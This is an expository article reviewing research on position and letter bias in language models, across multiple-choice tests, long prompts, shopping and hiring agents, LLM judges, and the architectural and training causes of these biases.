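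Using chi-squared tests, Tamba detected position bias only where a model's accuracy was roughly between 60% and 95%. The experiment used five MMLU subjects and four models: GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3. It tested all 24 orderings of every question and took 24,000 model calls, which works out to 50 questions per subject and model if the questions were spread evenly. Before seeing half of the data, Tamba published a digital fingerprint of the predictions so that any later change to them would be noticeable.

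An invented example shows why the upper limit exists. Suppose a model answers 50 questions in all 24 orderings and gets 98% of the 1,200 answers right. All 24 errors occur when the correct answer is at D, and the model picks A, B and C eight times each instead. In total, it chooses A, B and C 308 times each and D 276 times. The chi-squared value of these counts is 2.56, well below the usual threshold of 7.81 for four positions, although every error depends on position.

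Comparing accuracy by position would detect a case this extreme but miss a milder bias. If the correct answer were at D in nine of the 24 errors and at each of the other letters in five, the chi-squared value would be about 2.

Tamba reports that the strongest models score above the detectable range on standard MMLU, so a result of "no bias" there means that the test could not measure bias. The warning is sound, but the limits of that range do not apply generally. The upper limit would rise with more questions, and the lower one does not fit other models. LLaMA-30B had its 27-point gap with an ordinary accuracy of 53.1%, and Qwen3-0.6B, which Khan and colleagues found to be right only 49% of the time, changed its answer on 77% of questions over eight orderings.

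None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026. Testing them on standard MMLU would probably show little, since it was already too easy for earlier models.

### Harder questions and longer lists

MMLU-Pro, a harder test with about 14,000 questions and ten options per question, avoids the ceiling effect. Nowak and colleagues found that many models scored highest on it when the options were in their original order, and lost substantial accuracy after even minor changes to the answer's position. They attributed this to a reliance on position. Another possible cause is that some models were trained on the published questions with the options in that order.

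The largest recent effects come from decision models, which read a question and a list of options and return a probability for each option in a single pass, without writing any reasoning. Companies use them for quick choices such as routing a customer's message. In *Consider, Then Choose* (2026), shuffling the options of MMLU-Pro changed between 31.4% and 54.9% of the answers from each of five decision models. All five gave the same answer when sent an identical request twice, so these changes come from the order.

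In *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) tested ten decision models and counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in every order they tried. On MMLU-Pro, this strict score was 13.5% to 64.2% lower than the model's average accuracy. These are relative drops, so a model with 50% average accuracy and a 20% drop gets 40% of the questions right in every order.

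The loss was far greater with longer lists, though not necessarily because each reordering did more harm. Liu and colleagues had the models identify what a user wanted from a list of possible intentions. OpenAI's Decisions API lost 2.2% of its average accuracy with 4 options and 55.8% with 151. The researchers tried as many orders as there were options, so the model had 151 chances to make a mistake with the longer list and only 4 with the shorter one. A model with the same 0.74% chance of a mistake in every order would lose about 2% over 4 orders and about 67% over 151.

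A constant rate of slips cannot explain every case. Intern-Decision 4B kept 96.8% of its average accuracy with 4 options. At a constant rate, it would have kept about 53% with 60 options, but it kept only 7.5%.

Greater uncertainty is a likely reason. *Consider, Then Choose* measured how much probability Gemma 4 12B, a Google model, put on its leading option when it scored each option separately. The share of questions on which that probability was below 0.9 rose from 7% with 2 options to 29% with 20.

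Small effects add up when a task takes several decisions. Liu and colleagues tested the models on multi-step website tasks. At the first step, Mammoth 27B, one of the most robust models, kept 88.8% of its average success rate under the strict count. By the fifth step, it kept only 53.8%.

### Documents in the middle

The order of documents can also matter when a model has to search them for an answer. Models have tended to do best when the relevant document is at the beginning or end of the prompt and worse when it is in the middle, a pattern known as "lost in the middle". In an earlier study that Li and colleagues cite, GPT-3.5's accuracy dropped by more than 20 points when the relevant document was in the middle.

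Li and colleagues repeated the test with 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. They placed that document 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th or 20th and asked 500 questions in each of four languages. Most models still did somewhat better when it came first or last, but the differences were much smaller than 20 points. The gap between the best and worst positions averaged 8.0 points for Qwen3-1.7B, between 3.2 and 4.1 for the other Qwen and DeepSeek models, and 2.2 for GPT-5.2.

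Gaps of 2 points may be due to chance. The gap is the best of five scores minus the worst, so random changes alone make it positive. If any two placements produced different results on a random tenth of the 500 questions, the gap would average about 2.3 points. Arabic is a clearer exception, with gaps of 6.3 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 6.2 for DeepSeek-V4.

The thinking mode made both DeepSeek models' scores more even across the five places. To find out why, Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which it helped DeepSeek-V3.2. The ordinary mode failed to reconcile contradictory documents in 25 and overlooked the most relevant document in 18. They found no clear reason in the other 22. They selected only questions on which the thinking mode did better, so this doesn't show how often it did worse.

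Models can still fail badly when prompts are longer than twenty short documents. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) describes tests of nine models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on problems surrounded by other text, in prompts of about 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. Accuracy on maths word problems dropped by as much as 94 points when the problem moved from the end of the prompt to the middle. Some of the surrounding text consisted of other problems, with or without solutions. People usually put the question they want answered last, so position in those prompts may have been a clue to which problem to solve.

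Models do not always do worst on information in the middle of a prompt. In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025), this pattern disappeared once the prompt filled more than half of the context window, the largest amount of text that a model can take in. Accuracy for information at the beginning fell to the same level as the middle or lower, while accuracy for the middle did not improve. Moving an important document to the front may therefore help in a short prompt but not in a long one.

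## Do language-model agents favour a position when they buy, hire and judge?

Language-model agents favour some positions over others when they buy, hire and judge, but they don't all favour the same one. In a 2025 shopping experiment, GPT-4.1 tended to choose products on the left of the page, Claude Sonnet 4 those in the middle and Gemini 2.5 Flash those on the right. In hiring comparisons, the favoured position changed with the quality of the candidates. Most of these choices have no known correct answer, which makes it harder to tell when an agent has chosen a worse option because of its position.

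### A shop with shuffled shelves

Allouah and colleagues built ACES, a test environment that imitates the results page of an online shop, with eight products in two rows of four. They set up eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, each with eight real products from Amazon. The agent gets a screenshot and a request to buy something that would suit a typical person. It has to explain its reasoning before it puts a product in the cart.

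The researchers made 500 versions of the page for each category. In each version, they randomly shuffled the products, changed their prices, ratings and review counts, and assigned tags such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick". About two thirds of the new prices were between 26% below and 35% above the original. Because the products were placed at random, better products could not explain any extra sales from the top row.

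To separate the effect of position from everything else, Allouah and colleagues fitted a conditional logit model, a standard tool in economics for working out from many choices how much each feature counted. It gives every product on the page a score U, which is a sum of contributions:

U = product + row + column + tags + a × ln(price) + b × rating + c × ln(reviews)

The "product" term covers whatever draws an agent to a particular product regardless of the other features, such as a well-known brand. The chance that the agent picks product j is then

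P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σ exp(Uₖ)

where the sum runs over all eight products. Fitting the model means finding the contributions that make the agent's actual choices most probable. Only differences between scores matter, so the bottom row and the fourth column count as zero and the other places are measured against them.

In the October 2025 version of the paper, GPT-4.1's coefficient is 1.045 for the top row and 1.122 for the first column. The coefficients for the second and third columns are close to zero, at 0.019 and −0.013. If all eight products are identical, only position affects the predicted choice. GPT-4.1 would then choose the top row exp(1.045) = 2.84 times as often as the bottom row, or 74% of the time. It would choose the first column 3.07 times as often as the fourth, or 51% of the time across all four columns. Because the statistical model adds row and column effects separately,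 the two shares multiply, and the top-left product gets about 37% of all choices, compared with an even share of 12.5%.

The same calculation for all three models gives these shares, in percent, for identical products:

| Model and row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, top | 37.4 | 12.4 | 12.0 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4.1, bottom | 13.1 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, top | 11.5 | 27.0 | 23.4 | 15.4 |
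| Claude Sonnet 4, bottom | 3.4 | 7.9 | 6.9 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, top | 13.1 | 8.1 | 20.1 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, bottom | 9.3 | 5.8 | 14.3 | 12.1 |

These estimates come from choices among different products and are based on the assumption that a column has the same effect in both rows. They might be somewhat different if all the products on the page were identical.

All three models favour the top row, though Gemini 2.5 Flash does so only mildly. They favour different columns, which Columbia Business School summarises as left for GPT-4.1, centre for Claude and right for Gemini. An agent that treated a high rank as a sign of quality should favour the top left, where a ranked page begins. But Claude chooses that position less than half as often as the one beside it, and Gemini chooses the third column more often than the first.

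### Without the page, and with a warning

The preferences might come from how the models process screenshots, so Allouah and colleagues also gave the agents the same information as a plain data list, with no pictures or grid. Position still mattered, and Claude Sonnet 4 had the steepest preference. Its coefficients imply that, with identical products, it would choose the first on the list 30% of the time and the last 4%. GPT-4.1 would choose the first 27% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash would choose the third most often, at about 22%, but the researchers ran it on fewer lists, and its other places did not differ reliably from the last one.

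The effect therefore remained without the images, but which sellers benefited changed. A seller whose product came first would do badly with Claude on the grid, at 11.5%, and very well on the list.

The researchers also added a warning to the instructions: "Do not be influenced by the position of the product." This barely helped on the grid. With GPT-4.1, the top-left product's share works out at 37.5% in the baseline, a September 2025 rerun of the original instructions, and was 35.0% with the warning.

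Allouah and colleagues report no statistically significant change in position effects for either GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4. But in their table, Claude's top-row coefficient fell from 1.250 to 1.039, a drop of more than three standard errors, which suggests a significant change. The practical difference is small, since the top row's share of choices among identical products would fall from 78% to 74%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, that share would fall somewhat more, from 66% to 60%, but its preference for the third column over the fourth grew.

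The agents were warned to ignore position but not told that the order was random, so a model that treated rank as evidence of quality would have had no new reason to stop doing so. Still, the instruction was clear, and an agent that could follow it should have shown a much larger change.

### Newer models

A later version of the study adds models from the end of 2025. According to Agile Brand Guide's *Agent Visibility Is Model-Dependent*, an account written for marketers, the newer models almost never failed when one product was plainly cheaper or better rated. They still strongly preferred certain positions, though not always the same ones as the earlier models.

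Some 2026 results appear to show less position bias. The web page for Kireyev's hotel test, *A behavioral benchmark for LLM booking agents*, reports that GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the hotel shown first very close to 50% of the time, the rate expected from an agent with no position preference. Google's Gemma 3 models and the small Llama 3.2 3B chose the first hotel 60 to 65% of the time, and Mistral-Nemo 12B chose it 80.7% of the time.

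A score of 50% means there is no overall lean towards either position, but the choice could still flip often when the options swap positions. Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped often on test questions, even though its accuracy was even across positions. The share of hotel pairs on which the choice flips would show whether the same happens here.

### What a good place is worth

The logit model puts position and price on the same scale, so the effect of position can be expressed as a price difference. For GPT-4.1, the top row adds 1.045 to a product's score, and price has a coefficient of −1.612. A product in the top row can therefore cost exp(1.045/1.612) = 1.91 times as much as one in the bottom row and be equally likely to sell, a premium of 91%. Allouah and colleagues get 113% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two larger figures are rather large extrapolations, since the experiment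 seldom doubled a price.

The same conversion works for ratings, which the experiment varied by more realistic amounts. Moving from the bottom row to the top offsets a rating about 0.25 stars lower with Claude, 0.13 with GPT-4.1 and 0.06 with Gemini.

The effect of position depends on how close the choice already is, so these results don't mean that a GPT-4.1 user overpays by 91%. The statistical model predicts that if GPT-4.1 would buy a product 50% of the time from the bottom row, it would buy it 74% of the time from the top row. The same move would raise a 1% purchase rate to about 3%, and a 99% rate to 99.6%.

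When two products differ only by 0.2 stars in their rating, the coefficients imply that GPT-4.1 would buy the higher-rated one 84% of the time with no position effect. That rises to 94% when the higher-rated product is in the top row and the other is below it, and falls to 65% when they are swapped. Averaged over both arrangements, GPT-4.1 would buy the lower-rated product about 21% of the time instead of 16%.

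So the buyer's loss is fairly small, but the seller of the better product loses almost a third of its sales when the product is in the less favoured row. If the two products have the same rating, the buyer loses nothing, but each seller's share still moves between 26% and 74% depending on its row.

The simpler ACES tests, in which one offer was slightly better than several otherwise identical ones, support the view that position matters mainly when options are closely matched. GPT-4.1 missed a 1% discount 9.3% of the time, but missed discounts of 5% and 10% only a little over 1% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash never missed a discount of 5% or more, nor a rating advantage of 0.1 stars, although it clearly had position preferences in the main experiment. Those preferences must have affected its choices mainly when it had to weigh a cheaper product against a better-reviewed one.

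Position does not explain all the misses. The researchers read the agents' explanations and found that some agents had noticed the better offer but turned it down, for example because a lower price might be a display error.

Telling the agent what the buyer wants makes a larger difference than telling it to ignore position. When the instructions included the warning about position and also said that the user was price sensitive, GPT-4.1's price coefficient went from −1.586 to −9.243, and its top-row coefficient fell from 1.076 to 0.616. The extra price the agent would accept for a product in the top row fell from about 97% to 7% for GPT-4.1 and from about 105% to 11% for Claude Sonnet 4. On the plain list, GPT-4.1's preference for the first place disappeared. Most of the improvement on the grid came from the greater weight on price, so position may still affect which product the agent chooses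 when prices are about the same.

These results also call for caution about studies that assume strong position effects. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates a market in which position can add 1.30 to a product's score, while quality and price together vary it by only about 0.15. The paper bases this on a 77:23 split in agents' choices, the same as between Claude Sonnet 4's two rows. But such a split shows only how much position matters when products are otherwise equal. In ACES, a tenth of a star alone was worth 0.49 to Claude and 0.83 to GPT-4.1, so merit affects the simulated agents' choices far less than it affected those of the real agents.

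### Do people do better?

In Ursu's Expedia experiment, rank affected people's choices only because they didn't look at every listing. An agent can easily read a whole page, so one might expect rank not to affect its choices.

Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, looked at the two stages separately. They ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five language models at different settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it acts, and compared the results with data on human shoppers. The agents searched more widely than people. Like people, they were less likely to inspect listings further down, but the drop was smaller.

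Unlike people, the agents were least likely to inspect the listings in the middle, much as models can overlook a document in the middle of a long prompt. A seller can therefore do better in last place than in fifth.

At the second stage, when the agents chose what to buy, position effects appeared mostly at low reasoning effort. Higher effort reduced the disadvantage of middle positions in every model that showed it. Wadi and Ma conclude that a product's displayed attributes may matter more than its placement when agents search on people's behalf.

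This study and that of Allouah and colleagues mostly measure different things, although their findings sound opposite. ACES has no inspection stage, because all eight products and their details are in the screenshot from the start, so its position effects are effects on the choice itself. For their 2025 experiments, Allouah and colleagues also left out reasoning models and turned off reasoning in the others, on the grounds that shoppers want a quick answer. Wadi and Ma also found position effects at the choice stage when they tested agents in roughly this condition.

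The ACES agents on the grid still favoured certain positions even though they had to write out their reasons before choosing. A short explanation evidently isn't enough to prevent this, and the benefit that Wadi and Ma report may depend on the longer reasoning that models do in a dedicated mode. Running the ACES grid with one model at several levels of reasoning effort would test this.

The studies also differ in their findings about placement in general, and their design matters here too. An agent that opens listings one at a time can miss a good product either when it decides which listings to inspect or when it chooses among those it has inspected. A position effect at one stage is little evidence of an effect at the other. If a shop sends agents a short list with full details, there is no inspection stage, so any remaining position effect comes from the choice.

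*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 80,000 experiments in a realistic web shop. The choices of 17 agents depended strongly on order, ratings, prices and small nudges, and people were far less sensitive to these. This can be true alongside Wadi and Ma's result, because people skip more of a list than agents do but seem to be less influenced by an item's position once they have looked at it.

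### Hiring

An employer who asks a model to compare two applicants has to put one résumé first. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) tested how this order affects the model's choice, using pairs of résumés from four tiers of quality. It repeated the test with pairs of colours, also in four tiers, because choices between colours are largely free of the gender and racial biases that could influence a choice between people. This makes a preference for one position easier to attribute to the position itself.

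In both tasks, the models tended to pick the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. The quality level at which they switched varied between models. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, favoured the first candidate in the top two tiers and the second in the bottom two. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the first candidate in the top tier.

A position effect is easy to miss when its direction depends on how strong the candidates are. Suppose a model picks the first candidate in 65% of strong pairs and 35% of weak ones. An employer who tests it on equal numbers of both will see it pick the first candidate half the time, and may conclude that order makes no difference. If the employer then uses it to compare pairs from a shortlist of strong candidates, the first in each pair will be nearly twice as likely to be picked as the second.

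Testing only one tier of candidates can also mislead, because a correction that gives the first position less weight would reduce the bias among strong candidates but increase it among weak ones.

Someone who accepts the first candidate who is good enough, and otherwise takes the last one seen, would produce the same pattern in pairs, choosing the first of two strong candidates and the second of two weak ones. They would also pass over a better second candidate whenever the first was acceptable. But this rule cannot explain the preference for the middle position that *Fragile Preferences* also reports, because it would pick the first candidate when all are strong and the last when all are weak.

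The study found that models also preferred some names to others. Shuffling the résumés does not remove this effect, because the name moves with the candidate. Measuring it requires a second test, in which the same résumé appears under different names.

When position decides between two nearly equal options, the shopper or employer loses little, but the rejected applicant loses the job. If applicants are listed alphabetically or by time of application, the same people can lose close decisions at one employer after another, especially if many employers use the same model.

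### Judging other models' answers

Developers often use one language model to judge the answers of others. The judge receives a question and two answers and picks one as better. Developers then use its choices over many questions to rank the models that wrote the answers. The two answers are often close in quality, because people care most about comparisons between systems of similar ability.

The flip rate and the lean of the flipping verdicts together determine how much the order can distort such a ranking. Suppose the judge prefers system X's answer in both orders on a share W of the questions, and let FL be the share on which its verdict flips. On a share h of those flipping questions, it takes whichever answer comes first, and on the rest it takes whichever comes second. Then X's win rate is

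W + FL × h when its answers come first

W + FL × (1 − h) when they come second

The difference is FL × (2h − 1). It is zero if the flips are evenly divided, and as large as the flip rate if they all go the same way.

Suppose a judge has a flip rate of 9%, about the same as Jev's, and always picks the first answer when it flips. X wins in both orders on 46.5% of questions and Y on 44.5%, so X is slightly ahead. If the evaluator always lists X first, X wins 55.5% to 44.5%. If the evaluator always lists X second, X loses 46.5% to 53.5%. The order changes X's share of wins by nine points, although X's real lead is only two points.

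Putting each system first on half of the questions brings X's average back to 51%. That is enough for ranking the systems, but not when each verdict matters, such as when picking the answer a customer will see or labelling examples to train another model, because the judge's verdict on 9% of the questions would still depend on which answer came first.

In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, position affected the judges less on factual questions than on questions of preference. A plausible reason is that one answer to a factual question is often wrong, and a capable judge will reject it in either order. A judge has much less basis for choosing between two decent answers to a request for advice.

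*Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans* examined how models evaluate evidence that arrives in a sequence, and found stronger position biases in newer models than in their predecessors. People can give too much weight to what they hear first or last, and earlier work suggests that which one they overweight depends partly on whether they update their opinion as they go or only at the end. Many of the models behaved differently from people in this respect.

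A judge that reads two long answers is in a similar situation, since it must read one before the other. Higher scores on test questions are a poor guide to how fairly a model will judge, because a test question has a right answer that can outweigh the effect of order. When two answers are nearly equal, a judge may have little besides their order to decide by.

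## Why do language models come to prefer a position or a letter?

Some language models are more likely to write certain letters, whatever those letters stand for. Every model that writes text one token at a time also processes each option after a different stretch of text, so reordering the options changes how the model represents them. A model's position encoding and training data add further preferences. No single cause explains why one model favours A and another favours D.

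### A head start for some letters

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Ideally, the score for "A" would depend only on the option labelled A. Zheng and colleagues propose that it also contains a prior, a preference for the letter itself:

P(letter) ∝ prior(letter) × belief(option with that letter)

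Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the prior works like a fixed bonus on a letter's score.

Some evidence suggests that models handle the letters and the text of the options separately. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) compares two kinds of attention head, the parts of a network that copy information from one token to another. "Correct letter heads", which earlier work found in DeepMind's Chinchilla model, read the letters, while "decision heads" read mainly the text of the options. A letter preference could therefore arise when the model turns its choice into a letter, without affecting how it judges the options.

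Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, measured letter preferences on questions where the content could not favour either answer. They showed GPT-4 three random sets of items, such as countries, and asked which of the last two was closer to the first. They swapped the sets and the labels independently, so each label came first equally often. GPT-4 chose the set labelled B over the one labelled C 74% of the time.

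GPT-4 chose B 69% of the time even when asked which set was farther from the reference set. If it had favored B because B is closer in the alphabet to A, the reference set's usual label, it should have preferred C when asked this question.

Brucks and Toubia suggest that models favour more common tokens. Their evidence is that GPT-4's preference nearly disappeared when the labels were the symbols % and *, with GPT-4 choosing % 54% of the time. Other models fit this explanation less well. Llama 3.1 chose % as often as it had chosen B when the labels were letters (77%), and GPT-3's preference was stronger for % (77%) than for B (64%).

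### Each option follows a different text

Most language models are transformers, networks that pass information between tokens through a step called attention, repeated over many layers. In models that write text, attention is usually causal, meaning that each token receives information only from itself and the tokens before it.

When the radiator question lists its options in the order heat, light, solar, electrical, the model processes "heat" with access to the question but to none of the other options. It processes "light" with access to "heat" as well, "solar" with access to both of those, and "electrical" with access to all three. It has access to all four complete options only when it processes the text after the list, such as "Answer:".

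If "electrical" moves to the top, it loses access to the other three options, while "heat" gains access to one. The same words now have different internal representations, which the model has to compare at the end. The order can therefore change the answer, but this doesn't tell us which position benefits. The last option might gain from being processed with access to the others, or the first might gain from influencing how the model processes the rest.

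In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) studied a stronger version of this restriction by giving 21 small models a passage, a question and four options. Accuracy averaged 69.3% when the passage came first and 54.5% when it came after the options, which the models then had to process without using the passage. With the passage last, the models did hardly better than with no passage, although they could still repeat the options accurately.

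Unfamiliarity with the format explains little of this loss, because five worked examples raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. Flan-T5, a Google model that attends to its whole prompt in both directions, lost only 2.3 points when the passage came last.

Ok and Lee also copied the options' internal representations from the passage-first prompt into the passage-last prompt, which raised accuracy by 6.0 points. Repeating the options after the passage raised it by 8.2 points, recovering a little over half of the loss. When they kept the passage first but blocked the options from drawing on it, accuracy fell to 42.5%. This is well below the score with the passage last, so the block probably disrupted the models in other ways too.

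This is good evidence that causal attention can make order matter. But reordering only the options could have a much smaller effect, because an option, unlike the passage, usually doesn't contain information needed to judge the other options.

One of Ok and Lee's results also needs another explanation. Putting the passage last lowered accuracy by 22.4 points when the correct answer was A but only 9.9 when it was D, although the model could not use the passage when processing any of the options. They point out that D is closest to the passage, but a tendency to answer D when the passage helps little would produce the same pattern.

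### Early tokens and the encoding of position

Causal attention also gives early tokens more ways to influence the result. Information from the first token can reach the last one directly or through any token in between. Suppose there are only four tokens, one for each option, and each divides its attention equally among itself and all earlier tokens. The table shows the percentage that each option then contributes to the last token's representation.

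| Layers | heat | light | solar | electrical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 52 | 27 | 15 | 6 |
| 3 | 72 | 20 | 6 | 2 |

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that in a network made only of causal attention layers, the first token's share of cumulative attention approaches 100% as the number of layers grows. The first token in a prompt is usually part of the instructions, so the proof doesn't imply that option A dominates.

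In real transformers, each layer adds its result to the existing representation instead of replacing it, so a token keeps more of its own information. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) includes this in its theory, which often produces a U-shaped pattern, with the beginning and end of the prompt having the most influence. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, its estimates of each token's measured influence had about 85% less error on average than those of simpler versions.

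Positional encodings, which supply information about where tokens are, can pull towards the end of the prompt. A common type, rotary encoding, rotates the vectors that tokens use to find relevant information, by an angle that depends on their position. Wu and colleagues show that this can weaken attention between distant tokens. They also analyse a simpler encoding that subtracts a penalty m from the attention score for each token of distance. After t layers, the most influential token is about

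t / (eᵐ − 1)

tokens back. With 24 layers and a penalty of 0.1, that is 228 tokens. Doubling the number of layers moves the peak back to 456 tokens, while doubling the penalty brings it forward to 108. In this simplified network, a list at the end of the prompt would favour its early options, but the same list followed by several hundred tokens of other text would favour its late ones.

Transformers also tend to give disproportionate attention to the first few tokens of a prompt, which researchers call attention sinks. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) connects this tendency to position bias. Attention sinks are unlikely to explain a preference for option A directly, because the options rarely come at the very start of the prompt.

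Language models with similar architectures can favour different positions. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* had models choose among exam answers with the question hidden. Llama 3.1 8B chose A 92% of the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro chose B 59% of the time, and Mistral Large 3 chose D 43% of the time. All three are causal transformers, so much of the difference probably comes from training.

### What training data adds

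People who write exams don't always spread the correct answers evenly. In the Ukrainian exam from that study, the correct answer is A on 28.9% of questions and D on 21.5%. A model trained on many such questions could learn that A is a slightly better guess.

Models also place correct answers unevenly when they write questions themselves. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) had ten language models write multiple-choice questions about school subjects and news articles, and five models that also read images write questions about pictures. Llama models generally favoured A for the correct answer, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models favoured B, and Gemini models favoured B and C. Nearly all the models made D the correct answer too rarely.

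When the models wrote the options without letters, the correct answer shifted towards first place, plausibly because it is natural to write the right answer first and then invent wrong ones. The letters may prompt the model to imitate real exams, where the right answer is often further down.

The models partly determine where the correct answer will go before they write any options. Tang and colleagues could predict its letter better than chance from a model's internal activity while it processed the question. They then altered this activity in Llama-3.2-3B, using 200 questions for which it had originally put the correct answer at A. In the most effective setting, the answer moved to B in about 22% of cases, so the activity affects the position but is far from the only influence.

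If developers train new models on questions written by older ones, they could pass on the uneven placement of correct answers. It is less clear whether this affects how the new models answer questions. Llama 3.1 8B favours A both when it writes questions and when it guesses answers to hidden questions. DeepSeek and Qwen3 models favour B when writing questions, but their guesses match that preference less closely. DeepSeek V4 Pro also favoured B when guessing, while DeepSeek R1 chose D most often and Qwen3 32B chose B slightly less often than C or D.

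Wu and colleagues provide cleaner evidence by training small networks from scratch. Each network saw eight labelled items and had to give the label of the one that matched a target. When the match was always first or last in the training data, networks with positional encodings later did worst on matches in the middle, as larger models often do with documents. This weakness did not appear when the match was equally likely to be in any position. Herasimchyk and colleagues derive a similar pattern from the architecture, so it isn't settled how much of this weakness in large models comes from their training data.

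Models trained on the same data can still prefer different letters. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, tested three sizes of Llama 2 on school science questions. The 7-billion-parameter version chose A 57% of the time and never chose D. The 13-billion-parameter version chose A only 1% of the time, and both it and the largest version favoured C. Zheng and colleagues also found no consistent pattern within model families, and they suspect that the preference depends on how the training data interacts with model size and training settings.

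Models may also prefer the first option because they have learned from ordinary writing that people put better or more important things first. Brucks and Toubia tested this by telling GPT-4 where the order came from. It chose the first option 63.8% of the time when told that the order and labels were random, and 65.0% when told that the user had chosen them. If GPT-4 were inferring the user's intentions from the order, the difference should have been larger, unless it failed to apply what it was told.

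### Letters or positions?

Zheng and colleagues argue that letters matter more than positions. Their main evidence is that accuracy became much more even across the options when they removed the letters. Removing them worked well for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but accuracy remained clearly uneven for LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B, and it became slightly more uneven on some tests for two Llama 2 models. Removing the letters also changes the task, since the model has to write out or score the full text of an option, and some of the improvement may come from that change.

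Wei and colleagues kept the letters and varied them separately from the order. Applied to the radiator question, their design gives these prompts:

| Prompt | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 | Line 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A heat | B light | C solar | D electrical |
| Only the letters change | D heat | C light | B solar | A electrical |
| Only the order changes | D electrical | C solar | B light | A heat |
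| Both change | A electrical | B solar | C light | D heat |

In the second prompt, every option stays on its line but gets a new letter. In the third, every option keeps its letter but moves to a new line. A model whose bias depends only on letters would change some answers in the second prompt and none in the third.

In 17 of 18 comparisons, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and PaLM 2, three of the stronger models of the time, changed more answers when the order of the options changed than when the letters changed. On MMLU, for example, Gemini Pro changed 32% of its answers with the order and 19% with the letters, while GPT-3.5 changed 31% with the order and 24% with the letters. The Llama 2 models showed no consistent pattern.

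The results for GPT-3.5 appear to support both sides, even on the same test. The two studies used different versions of the model and different measures. Zheng and colleagues measured how unevenly accuracy was spread across the options, while Wei and colleagues counted changed answers. Order may change more answers while letters shift them more consistently toward particular options.

Brucks and Toubia found that both order and labels affected GPT-4's choices, and that the effect of order depended on the labels. GPT-4 chose the first option 54% of the time when the labels were letters and 73% when they were symbols. Brucks and Toubia suggest that the model relies more on order when the labels give it a weaker cue. A developer who replaces A and B with unfamiliar symbols could therefore reduce the bias toward a letter but increase the bias toward a position.

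In long lists, order seems to matter more than numbering. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) had models choose from as many as 160 numbered candidates. Most models favoured candidates near the top, and similar patterns remained when the numbering ran backwards. If the models had been drawn to low numbers, their preference should have moved to the bottom of the list.

Switching the labels from letters to digits is a weaker test than reversing their order. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Sonnet 4.6 avoided the first option with both letters and digits. But the first option always had the first symbol, so the model could have been avoiding whichever symbol starts a series rather than the first position.

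*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026), in its survey of the dispute, cites a finding that 43 models tended to choose "A" even when the options were in random order. It treats the bias as mainly a preference for certain tokens, but shuffling the options cannot distinguish a preference for the letter from a preference for the first position if "A" always stays on the top line.

So whether letters or positions matter more depends on the model. The strongest evidence for letters comes from 2023 models, and experiments that vary both letters and order mostly find that order has a substantial effect.

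### Why a small lean decides only close calls

Whatever its cause, a preference for a position or letter changes the answer only if it outweighs the difference in the options' content scores. Suppose a model adds 0.5 to the logit of whichever option comes first, and "light" comes before "heat". If the content of "heat" puts it ahead by 2.0, the model still chooses "heat", but if the lead is only 0.3, it chooses "light".

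| | Clear case | Close case |
|---|---|---|
| Heat's lead from content alone | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Heat's lead when it comes first | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Heat's lead when light comes first | 1.5 | −0.2 |
| Probability of "heat" when it comes first | 92% | 69% |
| Probability of "heat" when light comes first | 82% | 45% |
| Most probable answers | heat, heat | heat, light |

A model's answer flips only when its lean toward a position or letter is larger than the lead that content gives one option, so the same lean can change many answers on a hard test and few on an easy one. This fits the evidence that flips tend to occur when the two leading options have similar probabilities. It also fits the results of Wei and colleagues, who reversed the order of the options but kept the letters in place. Gemini Pro changed 16% of its answers on school science questions, where its accuracy was 84%, and 72% on maths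 problems, where its accuracy was 27%.

A fixed lean cannot be the whole explanation, however. If it were, subtracting it from every score would stop the flips, but Ok and colleagues found that dividing out a model's average letter prior barely changed the flip rate, partly because some previously stable answers began to flip. The lean may vary from question to question, or reordering may change how the model judges the options themselves, which causal attention allows. Errors in estimating the prior could also contribute, and the study doesn't separate these possibilities.

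### Can "always A" express indifference?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) suggest that models express indifference by choosing a fixed letter when the prompt forces them to pick. They asked GPT-4o whether it would prefer $3,000 or a car, and it answered A in both orders. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car in both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B when it had no clear preference.

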